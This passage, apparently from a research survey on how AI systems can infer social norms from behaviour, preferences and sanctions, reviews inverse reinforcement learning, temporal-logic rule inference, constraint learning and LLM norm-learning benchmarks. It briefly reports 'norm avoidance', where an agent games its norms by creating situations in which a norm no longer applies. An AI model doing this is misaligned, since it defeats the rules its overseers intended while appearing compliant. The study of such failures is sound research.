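A preference model that scores whole trajectories also avoids the problem. It can give the clerk 1 for treating the applicants alike and 0 for treating them differently, whatever the individual decisions were. A model that scores a trajectory by adding up rewards for single steps, as Christiano and colleagues' does, does not avoid the problem. But scoring whole trajectories takes more evidence, since the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, and Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning. The system that acts also needs a memory. A bus with no record of where it has been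 cannot alternate its exits, however well a model scores its trips.

The counterexample therefore shows that one common kind of reward function can fail to express a norm when the state leaves out something the norm depends on. It leaves open whether other preference models can rank trajectories as the norm does.

### Prices and prohibitions

Even a model that ranks every recorded trajectory correctly may represent a norm as a penalty that other gains can outweigh. The earlier reward function deducts 1 for the delay of stopping at a stop sign and 3 for crossing without stopping, so a car that maximises it will stop. If the passenger is late for a flight and the deduction for delay rises to 5, the car will cross without stopping, because that loses only 3. The same can happen with any finite deduction if the gain from breaking the norm is large enough.

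Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this difference mathematically by comparing methods that learn a prohibition separately with methods that fold it into the reward as a correction. The second kind is simpler, and *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that it performs at least as well as earlier methods. Yue and colleagues' bounds suggest that it needs less data, by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. That factor is 100 when γ is 0.9. But they proved that when a system moves to a new environment with different rewards, those rewards can cancel the correction, and the system may then break the prohibition.

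Many norms allow exceptions. Most people would approve of a driver who rolled through a stop sign at an empty junction with a dying passenger in the car. A model that treated the stop sign as an absolute prohibition would get this wrong, while one that attached a penalty to ignoring it might get it right. But any large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty, so a big enough bonus for punctuality would have the same effect as an emergency.

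Writing norms as explicit rules does not solve the problem, because an agent can still trade one rule off against another. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) inferred how much weight a simulated agent gave to each of several rules from its behaviour when they conflicted. One rule required it to stay in a "good" cell of a small grid, and another required it to keep out of a "bad" cell on the direct route there. When the second rule had less than about 1.8 times the weight of the first, the agent went straight through the bad cell. At higher weights it took longer and longer detours, and above 14 times it gave up on reaching the good cell. Arnold and colleagues propose instead to put norms first and use rewards only to choose among the actions that best satisfy them.

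A score also does not identify which rule was broken. A trajectory may lose 3 points because the driver ignored a stop sign or parked across a hospital entrance. If the town later removes the stop sign, nobody can tell from the total which part of it should change. In the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) warns that penalties do not guarantee which norms an agent has learned or which it will favour when they conflict. Alcaraz also describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms, for instance by creating a situation where a norm no longer applies. The Ik who mended their roofs at night were supposedly doing something similar, and a system with explicit rules can do it too.

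### Inferring rules in temporal logic

If a step-by-step reward is the wrong form for a norm, a learner could look for a rule instead. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It adds four operators to ordinary logic: G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The first norm for the bus becomes

$$G\,(\text{station} \rightarrow X\,(\text{roundabout} \wedge X\,\text{hospital}))$$

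Whenever the bus is at the station, the formula requires it to be at the roundabout one step later and at the hospital one step after that. The rule refers directly to where the bus has been, so nobody has to decide in advance what to add to the state. Software can translate the formula into a small machine that stores exactly as much of that history as the rule requires.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, developed a way to infer such rules from behaviour. For each candidate rule, the method finds the smallest number of moments to delete from the record for the rule to hold, with later moments counting for less. If the rule is "the room is always clean" and the room was dirty at three moments out of ten, the total is a little under 3. The method then subtracts the total expected from random behaviour, so a rule that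 nobody could break, such as "the room is either clean or dirty", gets no credit for fitting the record. Finally, it counts the symbols in each rule, so that a shorter rule scores better than a longer one that fits equally well.

There are too many formulas to check each one, so the method starts with 100 and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones over 50 generations. It keeps every formula that no other formula beats on both fit and length.

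In one test, a simulated vacuum cleaner with a weak battery followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". In all 20 runs, the method instead returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean", which are shorter and explain the behaviour about as well. The old problem that several rules can fit one record gets worse with a more expressive language, which supplies more candidates. Each run of the more thorough version took about nine hours for a world with 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a reward function could have expressed the rules in their tests, so the tests do not demonstrate an advantage over IRL.

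A second test helps separate aims from outcomes. An agent kept trying to reach a good state but succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. The method found the right rule in all 20 runs when it used the agent's choice of actions, but when it used only what happened, it usually returned a contradiction that no behaviour could satisfy.

The method tolerates occasional violations, but it assumes that the demonstrators are trying to follow some rule and that the learner has an accurate model of how actions lead to outcomes. It will also find rules where no norm exists. Kasenberg and colleagues applied it to 50 simulated agents that were only pursuing random rewards, and following the inferred rules often earned nearly as much reward as the agents had. They see this as an advantage because the method can predict many kinds of behaviour. It is a drawback for someone who wants to know a society's norms,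 because the method can't distinguish a rule that describes a habit or a personal goal from one that describes a norm. If it were fitted to film of the invented junction, it would probably return a rule about slowing down.

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested that a learner could put demonstrators in new situations chosen to reveal their rules. Research on this idea continues, for example in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026).

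### Learning constraints from what people never do

People mostly obey prohibitions, so forbidden actions rarely appear in their behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer prohibitions from these missing actions. Their method starts with a known reward, predicts what people would do if nothing were forbidden, and looks for predicted actions that nobody took.

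Suppose that drivers facing a queue can drive along the pavement, wait, or take a detour, with rewards of 0, −1 and −2. The maximum entropy formula predicts that

$$P(\text{pavement}) = \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{-1} + e^{-2}} = \frac{1}{1.50} = 0.67$$

If the film shows hundreds of drivers and none on the pavement, the prediction is badly wrong. Forbidding the pavement reduces the denominator from 1.50 to 0.50, which makes everything the drivers did about three times as likely. The method adds whichever constraint removes the most predicted behaviour without excluding anything the film shows, then repeats until further constraints bring little improvement.

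This helps distinguish forbidden acts from merely odd ones. People would gain nothing by walking backwards to work, so the method does not predict that they will and infers nothing from the absence of such behaviour. For the same reason, it misses some real constraints. In a simulated grid, it failed to detect that one diagonal move was forbidden, because the move led away from the goal and no agent would have made it anyway.

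Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. They first used IRL to learn a reward from people walking through the empty room. The method then correctly inferred that the middle was blocked, though it also marked three squares that were free. The test shows how to measure what people do when a constraint is absent, although the constraint here was an obstacle rather than a norm. For most norms, researchers can't make this measurement because they can't observe the same society without the norm.

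Inferring constraints from behaviour requires a known reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same demonstrations, so researchers usually assume the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. If drivers avoid the pavement only because it damages their tyres, a modeller who leaves tyre damage out of the reward will wrongly infer that they are following a rule against driving there.

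Scobee and Sastry's method also requires demonstrators who never break the norm. If one driver in 1,000 drives on the pavement, the method cannot forbid it, because the constraint would rule out a recorded demonstration. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same assumption of valid demonstrations in this line of work. Such a method could not learn that drivers ought to stop at a stop sign if most of them roll through it.

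A learned constraint may also differ from the rule it appears to express. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint-learning methods tend to recover the situations in which failure has become inevitable, rather than the failure itself. For example, they might forbid a car from being ten metres from a red light at 60 miles per hour, because it could no longer stop. That constraint depends on the brakes of the cars in the data and would be wrong for a heavier lorry. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) continues work on the approach.

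Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, use an even simpler method that needs no known reward. If all demonstrators take the same action in a state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each of them as permitted. It treats any action that no demonstrator takes in that state as forbidden.

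They tested this in a simulated supermarket, using 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket. Of the 349 positions where the learner had to decide what to do, it found a single obligatory action in 278, so it had little left to learn. It completed the task almost every time from the start and never broke a norm. A conventional learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. On a full shopping trip, the conventional learner could break norms more than 50 times in a single attempt at the start of training.

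This is a good way to keep a robot from taking bad actions while it learns, but most of the 278 "obligations" are just steps along an efficient route. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action may look obligatory only because it is the best one. A second procedure finds more general rules by comparing what changes between places that all the shoppers visit. From two shopping trips, it inferred that a shopper must at some point take a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Paying is a norm in most shops, but buying something is not. The method also assumes that every demonstrator obeys the norms and that actions always have the expected result. In ShopWorld, where everyone steals, it would classify paying as forbidden.

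### Shared norms and separate desires

A learner that knew what people wanted could see where norms constrained them, but it usually has to infer both desires and norms from the same behaviour. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, suggest that people tell the two apart by assuming that desires differ from person to person, while a norm applies to everyone in the same setting. For example, one customer who carries a tray across the room in a foreign cafeteria may simply like tidiness, but if ten strangers do it, a shared norm is a better explanation than ten individual preferences for tidiness.

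In their model, each person's action depends on that person's desire and on whether a norm exists. The model starts with a probability for each and updates it by Bayes' rule as people act. A violation lowers the probability that the norm exists but does not reduce it to zero, so the people the model learns from need not always follow the norm.

Tan and Ong compared the model with the judgements of 200 Americans, who read about someone leaving a tray in a restaurant and someone dropping paper in the street. In each story, a bystander then either objected or said nothing. Some participants estimated how likely people were to act in various ways, given their desires and the norm, and the model used these estimates as its probabilities. Others judged how likely the norm and the desires were after learning what the characters did. Their belief in the norm fell when they read about the violation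 and rose again if the bystander objected.

The researchers also removed one factor at a time from the model. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and the participants' judgements, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Version of the model | Returning a tray | Not littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

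Tan and Ong conclude that accurate predictions require both factors. The results for the littering story support this, but in the tray story the model did equally well without the norm. Two other versions that included both factors did better on the tray story, at 0.974 and 0.981, but they fitted the littering story less well and conflicted with participants' other answers. The evidence that people need the idea of a norm to understand what they see therefore comes mainly from the littering story. Many participants were also sure that the norms existed before anyone in the story had acted. The experiment tested whether the model's reasoning matches people's, not whether either would correctly identify the norms of an unfamiliar society.

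Of these methods, the Bayesian one is the best suited to the invented junction, where 20 of 100 drivers stopped. Suppose a modeller believes that, because rolling through is so tempting, only 20 per cent of drivers would stop even if there were a norm, and that 2 per cent would stop without one. The film then favours the norm by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.20}{0.02}\right)^{20} \left(\frac{0.80}{0.98}\right)^{80} \approx 9 \times 10^{12}$$

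so a model can infer a norm of stopping from film in which most drivers break it. But if the modeller thinks that 20 per cent would stop anyway, for fear of a crash, the factor is exactly 1 and the film is no evidence at all. If the modeller expects 90 per cent of drivers to obey a real norm, the same film becomes overwhelming evidence that none exists. Tan and Ong could ask their participants for these percentages, but film of the junction does not contain them.

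## Does evidence of approval and disapproval work better than evidence of conduct?

Tan and Ong's method can infer a norm of stopping from film of the invented junction, but only if the modeller already knows how many drivers would stop without the norm. A more direct approach is to collect evidence of what people approve of. Researchers have done this by asking people to judge trajectories, recording how agents react to one another's conduct, and comparing encounters that went well with those that went badly.

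### Judging a decision or its outcome

At the invented junction, switching from demonstrations, which record what people did, to comparisons, which record what judges think of it, reversed the sign of the learned reward. But a developer who fits a model to comparisons still has to assume something about how the judges decide. The usual version of the Bradley-Terry method assumes they tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward.

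The assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward looks wrong in an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the driving in the second.

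The researchers propose that people judge how far each driver fell short of the best available choices. They call this shortfall regret. If actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V(\text{start}) - \big[R(\tau) + V(\text{end})\big]$$

where V is the best total reward obtainable from a state onwards. Suppose a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 10. The speeding car starts in a safe position, worth 0, and ends in one where a crash is certain, worth −10, so its regret is 10. The other car starts where a scrape is the best it can hope for, and a scrape is what it gets, so its regret is 0. If judges add up rewards, they will prefer the speeding car 73 per cent of the time. If they go by regret, they will prefer it less than once in 20,000 comparisons.

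The researchers found that regret modelled people's actual comparisons better, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) takes the same view. A developer who wrongly assumes that judges add up rewards may conclude that the judges object to speeding near a wall in itself. The resulting model would rank these two clips correctly, but it might also penalise a car with better brakes that could easily stop in time.

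Developers can avoid some of this ambiguity by choosing the clips carefully. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the two accounts make the same predictions if both clips start in the same state, run until the task ends, and show actions with predictable results. Clips of a second or two, like those Christiano and colleagues used, often end before a decision's consequences are visible.

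### Two judges and 200 collisions

Judges may also care about something other than what the developer wants them to assess. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) used comparisons to teach a simulated car what to do when braking can no longer prevent a collision. They wrote 200 scenarios in which the car could keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. A codebook specified the correct action under utilitarianism, which they took to be the one with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The correct action was to keep course in 60 scenarios, swerve left in 100 and swerve right in 40.

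Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, then compared pairs of trajectories and said which was more ethically appropriate. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to their answers. The car's reward combined the model's scores, weighted 0.7, with a set of fixed safety constraints, weighted 0.3.

After two million training steps, the car chose the codebook's action in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. A car that always swerved left would have been right in half of the full set. When the researchers removed the human feedback and rewarded the car directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

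Mbrice and colleagues report that in about half of the scenarios, the car trained on feedback chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties. They conclude that the judges rewarded apparent heroism. They also suggest omission bias, a tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by doing nothing.

The car swerved right in some of the 200 scenarios but never left, and neither heroism nor a dislike of intervening would explain the difference. Mbrice and colleagues say that the reward model overfitted to noise in the judges' answers, which seems a likelier explanation. Two judges are also too few to distinguish a common human bias from a personal quirk.

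The accuracy figures also measure agreement with utilitarianism rather than with the judges. If the judges were not utilitarians, even a perfect model of what they approved of would have scored badly. The researchers could have measured faithfulness to the judges by leaving some comparisons out of the training data and checking whether the model predicted them.

Judges may still respond to whatever is most striking in a clip. Their answers can also depend on whose position they imagine being in. Mbrice and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, which found that people favoured utilitarian choices by driverless cars in the abstract but resisted those choices when they or their families would be affected. A developer who asks only one version of the question could mistake the effect of its wording for a norm.

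### Inferring a rule from reactions

People also express approval and disapproval without being asked. For Hart, a rule differs from a habit partly because people criticise those who break the rule. A learner that records these reactions therefore has evidence that a record of conduct alone lacks.

Mistakes made by a learner without this evidence show why it might help. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a simulated orchard beside a river, where agents gather apples and have to keep the water clean. Their learner starts with a list of 68 possible rules, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory. It assumes that everyone else knows the rules and pursues their own interests within them. For each candidate rule, it works out how likely the others' latest actions would be if that rule were in force,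 and then updates its belief:

$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{rule}) \times P(\text{rule})$$

The learner observed three experienced agents who followed five rules. Within 300 steps it had identified most of the rules with high confidence, whereas earlier methods that learned from punishment by trial and error needed millions of steps. On average it found 83 per cent of the real rules, but only 32 per cent of the rules it inferred were real. When only one rule was in force, just 6 per cent of the inferred rules were real.

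Some of the false rules were side effects of the real ones. For example, the learner inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted, because the others always cleaned it before it got that bad. It also doubted a real rule that farmers must pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to deliver the apples and often failed, which looked the same as having no duty to pay.

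These experiments did not include sanctions, but Oldenburg and Tan point out that sanctions would provide evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to follow it. Sanctions might have corrected both mistakes. If nobody had objected when an agent walked beside a filthy river, the learner would have had a reason to drop the false rule. A complaint from an unpaid cleaner would have supported the real rule.

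Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built a learner that uses sanctions. In their simulated games, agents can punish their neighbours with a beam. Whenever one agent is close enough to punish another, every learner receives a record of the scene and of whether the punishment happened. The scene counts as an example of disapproval if it did and of approval if it did not. A neural network learns to predict approval or disapproval from the scene.

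Counting silence as approval can mislead where people seldom react. Vinitsky and colleagues compare sanctions to drivers honking at one another, and count each moment when a driver within earshot does not honk as approval. Suppose that at the invented junction, other drivers see 40 of the 80 people who roll through, and honk at two of them. The network would then predict a 5 per cent chance of disapproval. The agents in these games treat an act as disapproved of only if that chance is at least 50 per cent, so they would classify rolling through as approved, even though 90 of the 100 drivers think it is worse than stopping.

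Two honks can still be strong evidence if people rarely honk without a norm. Suppose that witnesses honk at 5 per cent of drivers who roll through if there is a norm against it, and at 0.5 per cent if there is none. The record then favours the norm by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.005}\right)^{2} \left(\frac{0.95}{0.995}\right)^{38} \approx 17$$

If nobody honked, the same 40 encounters would count against the norm by a factor of about 6. The modeller therefore needs to know how readily people honk, both with a norm and without one, because silence is not evidence for or against the norm where people never honk.

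A learner also has to work out what each reaction means. Drivers honk to warn people of danger as well as to rebuke them. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that whether a response expresses approval or disapproval is itself a convention that has to be learned. On this account, sanctions also influence people who see or hear about them. A driver stuck behind someone who has stopped fully at an empty junction may honk from impatience. A learner that treats the honk as a sanction will count it as evidence against stopping.

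### Telling rules from habits

Two studies from late 2026 test whether language models can infer an unfamiliar rule from other agents' reactions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, put a newcomer into a simulated community with a hidden norm. They invented 50 arbitrary norms so that models could not rely on what they learned in training. For example, people may leave only by the left door, the queue at the counter must bend to the right, or movement is allowed only on even-numbered turns.

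The newcomer spends 200 steps in a café with five to nine other agents, at least one of whom doesn't know the norm. Anyone who breaks the norm immediately gets a red cross that everyone can see. At each step, the newcomer chooses an action and writes down what it thinks the norm is. It then uses its final belief to complete new tasks in which the shortest route would break the norm. Li and colleagues call it a joint success if the newcomer finishes the task without breaking the norm.

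| | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller models scored 4 per cent at most. GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than twice as high when it was given the norm, so its main difficulty was inferring the norm.

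For the human figure, Li and colleagues counted only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each attempted two norms from a set of 25, or about four attempts per norm. The aim was to check that people could solve the tasks, so the figure does not show that a typical person would beat the best model.

The models' beliefs improved most after the models broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move near members of another group. It then saw other agents make 173 such moves without punishment, but it revised this belief only after it was punished itself. Every violation in this community drew a sanction, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the belief. Most human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others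 and on their own mistakes.

Part of this difference may come from how the experiment presented the evidence. When a model was punished, its prompt included this in words and its memory recorded it, while punishments of other agents appeared as marks in an image. But this would not explain why the models ignored unpunished moves that contradicted their beliefs.

Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms. Its joint success rate on other norms of the same types rose from zero to 13.7 per cent at best, but it still made little use of evidence of others' conduct.

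In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) made the sanction much less informative. Their newcomer is a small language model that discusses exam questions with two other models. The other two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm, such as including a star or writing "drendal" instead of "and". If a message breaks the norm, the newcomer gets only the reply "No response", which doesn't indicate what was wrong. Many human sanctions are like this, since people often avoid someone without saying why.

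Newcomers with only a memory of the last ten discussions did not reliably learn any of the 48 norms. They did better when a second model edited their messages to match the norm. With the best editing method, their messages followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time.

The researchers then gave the other agents habits that had nothing to do with the norm. For instance, an agent might always use a particular word, though no agent refused to answer messages without it. The editing models copied these habits along with the norm, and the models that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits. In one case the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the model's description of the norm also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

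Methods that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied the habits somewhat less. The researchers also made the habits use up limited space, by capping messages at 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. This did not help. The newcomers' messages followed the norm much less often, and their exam answers got worse. Children, by contrast, copy unnecessary actions less when copying has a drawback, according to a 2016 study that Wynn and colleagues cite.

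*NormGym* included a similar test with a better result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. However, it had already mastered these norms, and a red cross appears right after the offending act, whereas "No response" could be a reaction to anything in the message. Sanctions probably help a learner separate rules from habits mainly when it can see what provoked them.

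Both studies made the problem easier than it is in real life. The norms never changed, members of the community enforced them consistently, and whatever they punished was a violation by definition. The results show that a system can have good evidence of disapproval and still learn mostly from behaviour that nobody cares about. Neither study fitted a preference model to a large record of sanctions, so they don't show how well that would work.

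### Learning from encounters that go well

A developer who has no record of judgements or reactions may still know how each encounter ended. Yang and colleagues used outcomes as evidence in their game of pedestrians and cars, which 96 people played. Both players started with 50 points and lost some whenever they changed speed. Whoever crossed first gained another 50. A collision left the driver with −100 and the pedestrian with −150. The players' combined score was therefore 150 if they avoided a collision without changing speed, and −250 if they collided.

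The researchers used an angle to describe how much each player seemed to care about the other's progress, from 0 degrees for pure selfishness to 90 for pure altruism. In the best encounters, the two players' angles quickly added up to about 90 degrees, because one pressed on while the other gave way. In collisions, the sum stayed below 90 because neither gave way.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether imitation worked as well. They trained one AI player on all the human games and three others on progressively better selections. None of the four matched the player built on the researchers' principles. The one trained only on the best encounters did worse than the other three, probably because it had never seen anyone recover from a bad start. Removing bad examples can therefore make imitation worse, even when the developer has a clear standard for identifying them. These players competed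 against other AI players, not against people.

The 43 per cent advantage over pairs of humans came from a separate test, in which the player built on the principles faced 24 new participants. There, it scored only 12 per cent higher than an AI player told to put avoiding collisions first. That cautious player must have outscored the human pairs by about 28 per cent (1.43/1.12 = 1.28), so much of the improvement on human play may have come from crashing less often. The human players were also paid according to how their own points ranked against other players' points, so they were not trying to maximise the joint score.

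Players can coordinate successfully without approving of who goes first. A smooth encounter earns the same total whether the car or the pedestrian goes first, so the scores don't show which of them people think *ought* to go first. In the human games, cars tended to go first even when neither side had a head start. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the pedestrian's larger penalty for a collision. They built the pattern into their AI player by encouraging it to be more assertive when it controlled the car and more cautious when it controlled the pedestrian.

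A rule that whoever would be hurt more has to give way may well reduce collisions, but many people would object to it. The researchers did not ask the players what they thought was right. A community where cars always yield to pedestrians could coordinate equally well, and its members might approve of its rule much more.

### Rules that people enforce but do not support

Even a perfect record of sanctions can differ from what people approve of. In one of Vinitsky and colleagues' games, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents prefer to eat red berries and half prefer green. But if they happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish those who don't, they learn to treat planting blue as approved conduct. Some groups ended up growing mostly blue berries, although no member preferred that outcome to a field of red or green.

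The researchers had built in a reward for punishing whatever the group seemed to disapprove of, so the simulation does not show how often people behave this way. But people have a similar motive when they scold others to avoid seeming lax. Under pluralistic ignorance, they may all enforce a rule that hardly any of them supports. Suppose 90 of 100 villagers see nothing wrong with mowing the lawn on a Sunday, but each believes the others object. If many of them scold anyone they catch mowing, a learner will infer a strong norm against it. Private comparisons would be more likely to reveal that most villagers don't mind.

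Sanctions can also become scarce because they work. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop updating their network partway through training, because the agents' scores otherwise rose and then fell. They suggest that once punishment had nearly eliminated an act, the network may have had no recent examples of it and forgotten that the group disapproved. The act could then return. A model that developers keep updating with recent data could have the same problem with any norm that people rarely break.

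People can't react to violations they don't notice. Nobody else could see the students' dice in the Zurich experiment, so no student who lied met with disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues' method would leave those lies out of the record, since no one was in a position to punish them. The method would do worse in a shop where an assistant stands near every thief but notices only one theft in ten. It would record the other nine as approved, although the assistant would have objected to them.

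## Whose norms does the dataset record?

Even a perfect record of approval comes from particular people. The simulated car that learned what to do in unavoidable collisions had two judges, and the GPS records from Pittsburgh came from 25 taxi drivers. It matters whom a developer records because people in a society disagree about norms. A single model fitted to all of them can also represent preferences that none of them has.

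### One town, two rules

In an invented town, drivers often overtake cyclists on narrow roads. Of 100 residents, 60 think a driver ought to sound the horn first as a warning. The other 40 think this is wrong, because it startles the cyclist. A developer shows each resident a clip of a driver who honks and a clip of one who doesn't, and asks which is the better way to drive. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives

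$$R(\text{honk}) - R(\text{silent}) = \ln(60/40) = 0.41$$

This is a mild preference for honking, which nobody in the town holds. All 100 residents have firm views, and a model fitted to either group alone would give that group's rule a very large advantage. A car that maximises the pooled reward will honk at every cyclist, so the views of the 40 have no effect on what it does.

The model would also learn 0.41 in a town where everyone is nearly indifferent and picks the honking clip 60 per cent of the time. The developer could tell the two towns apart by asking each resident twice. Everyone in the divided town would give the same answer both times, but only 52 per cent would in the indifferent town (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). This works only if the dataset records which answers came from the same person, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that such information is often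 missing.

Pooling also confuses how many people hold a view with how strongly they hold it. Suppose honking has a reward advantage of 2 for each of the 60 and a disadvantage of 4 for each of the 40. On average, honking is worse:

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 4 = -0.4$$

The 60 will pick the honking clip about 88 per cent of the time, and the 40 about 2 per cent. Honking therefore wins 54 per cent of all comparisons, so the pooled model gives it an advantage of 0.14. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes work by Shirali and colleagues, who found conditions under which the best single policy maximises average reward across types of people. Here the pooled model scores the opposite policy higher. Even a developer who knew which resident gave each answer would have to assume that rewards are comparable between people, since the 40 might simply answer more carefully.

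### Who gets into the record, and how often

People who contribute more data have more influence on the model. Suppose the 60 residents who favour honking answer two questions each, while the 40 who oppose it answer six each, perhaps because many of them cycle and care more about the subject. The dataset then contains 120 answers for honking and 240 against. The model learns an advantage of ln(120/240), or −0.69, for honking, so it ranks silence higher even though most residents favour honking.

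A developer can correct this by giving every person the same total weight, however many answers they gave. It is harder to correct for people who hardly appear at all. If only five of the 40 opponents answer, a developer who knows the group's true size can count each of them eight times, but one careless answer then counts as eight. If none of them answer, no weighting will help. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) therefore develops a method for choosing, before any answers come in, whose preferences to collect.

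The norms a dataset records also depend on where the data was collected. The same residents might approve of honking on a blind bend and object to it outside a hospital, and a dataset from mountain roads would contain only the first view.

### Several groups with shared values

A model can learn several sets of preferences instead of pooling them into one. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this for choices between single options, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended it to trajectories in 2026. They argue that a society's value system is better described as several value systems, each held by a different group, than as one aggregate.

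The developer starts with a list of values, such as safety and quiet in the town above. Each value has its own function, which scores every option by how safe it is, for example, or how quiet. The whole society shares these functions, which the researchers call a grounding. The model learns them from people's judgements of which of two options is safer or quieter, regardless of which they would choose themselves.

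Groups differ only in how much weight they give to each value. The score that group l gives to a trajectory is

$$R_l(\tau) = \sum_i w_{l,i}\, A_i(\tau), \qquad \sum_i w_{l,i} = 1$$

where A_i(τ) measures how well the trajectory serves value i, and w_{l,i} is the weight that the group gives to that value. Suppose honking scores 1 for safety and 0 for quiet, and staying silent scores the reverse. A group with weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for quiet will prefer honking, by 0.8 to 0.2. A group with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 will prefer silence. The two groups disagree about what drivers should do, although they agree about what is safe and what is quiet.

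The program has to infer who belongs to which group from people's choices. It starts with a guess and assigns each person to the group whose weights best match that person's choices. It then adjusts the weights and the shared meanings to fit the new groups, and repeats both steps. Because this process can get stuck on a poor grouping, the program keeps several candidate solutions and sometimes alters one at random, for instance by adding or removing a group. When learning the shared meanings conflicts with matching people's choices, the program gives priority to the shared meanings.

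Three measures describe the result. All of them use discordance, the share of pairs that two rankings order differently.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 minus the average discordance between the shared meaning of a value and each person's own judgements about that value |
| Representativeness | 1 minus the average discordance between each person's choices and the ranking of their group |
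| Conciseness | The smallest discordance between the rankings of any two groups |

In the divided town, a single group has a representativeness of 0.6, because its ranking is right for 60 residents and wrong for 40. With two groups, representativeness rises to 1, and conciseness is also 1 because the groups disagree about the only pair. If the program split the 60 into two groups with the same ranking, representativeness would stay at 1 but conciseness would fall to 0. Coherence and representativeness average each person's answers before averaging across people, so someone who answers often counts no more than anyone else.

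### Swiss train passengers

The 2025 study used real choices by 388 people in Switzerland. In a survey, each person chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort.

Representativeness was 80.7 per cent with one group, 81.5 per cent with two and 84.5 per cent with three. The one-group model gave almost all the weight to comfort, and the three-group solution had a conciseness of 0.43. The researchers had planned to judge solutions by dividing conciseness by the remaining error (1 minus representativeness). This ratio was highest with two groups, but they preferred three because representativeness rose more noticeably, so the number of groups was partly a matter of judgement.

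| Group | Average number of people | Main weights | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The program had no information about why people were travelling, but the groups differed in trip purpose. Business trips were about 2.4 times as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shopping trips were about 1.9 times as common in the cost group. The researchers take this as a sign that the groups are meaningful. It also suggests that the groups partly reflect the kind of trip and not only lasting differences between people. The same person may pay for speed on a business trip and look for the cheapest ticket when going shopping.

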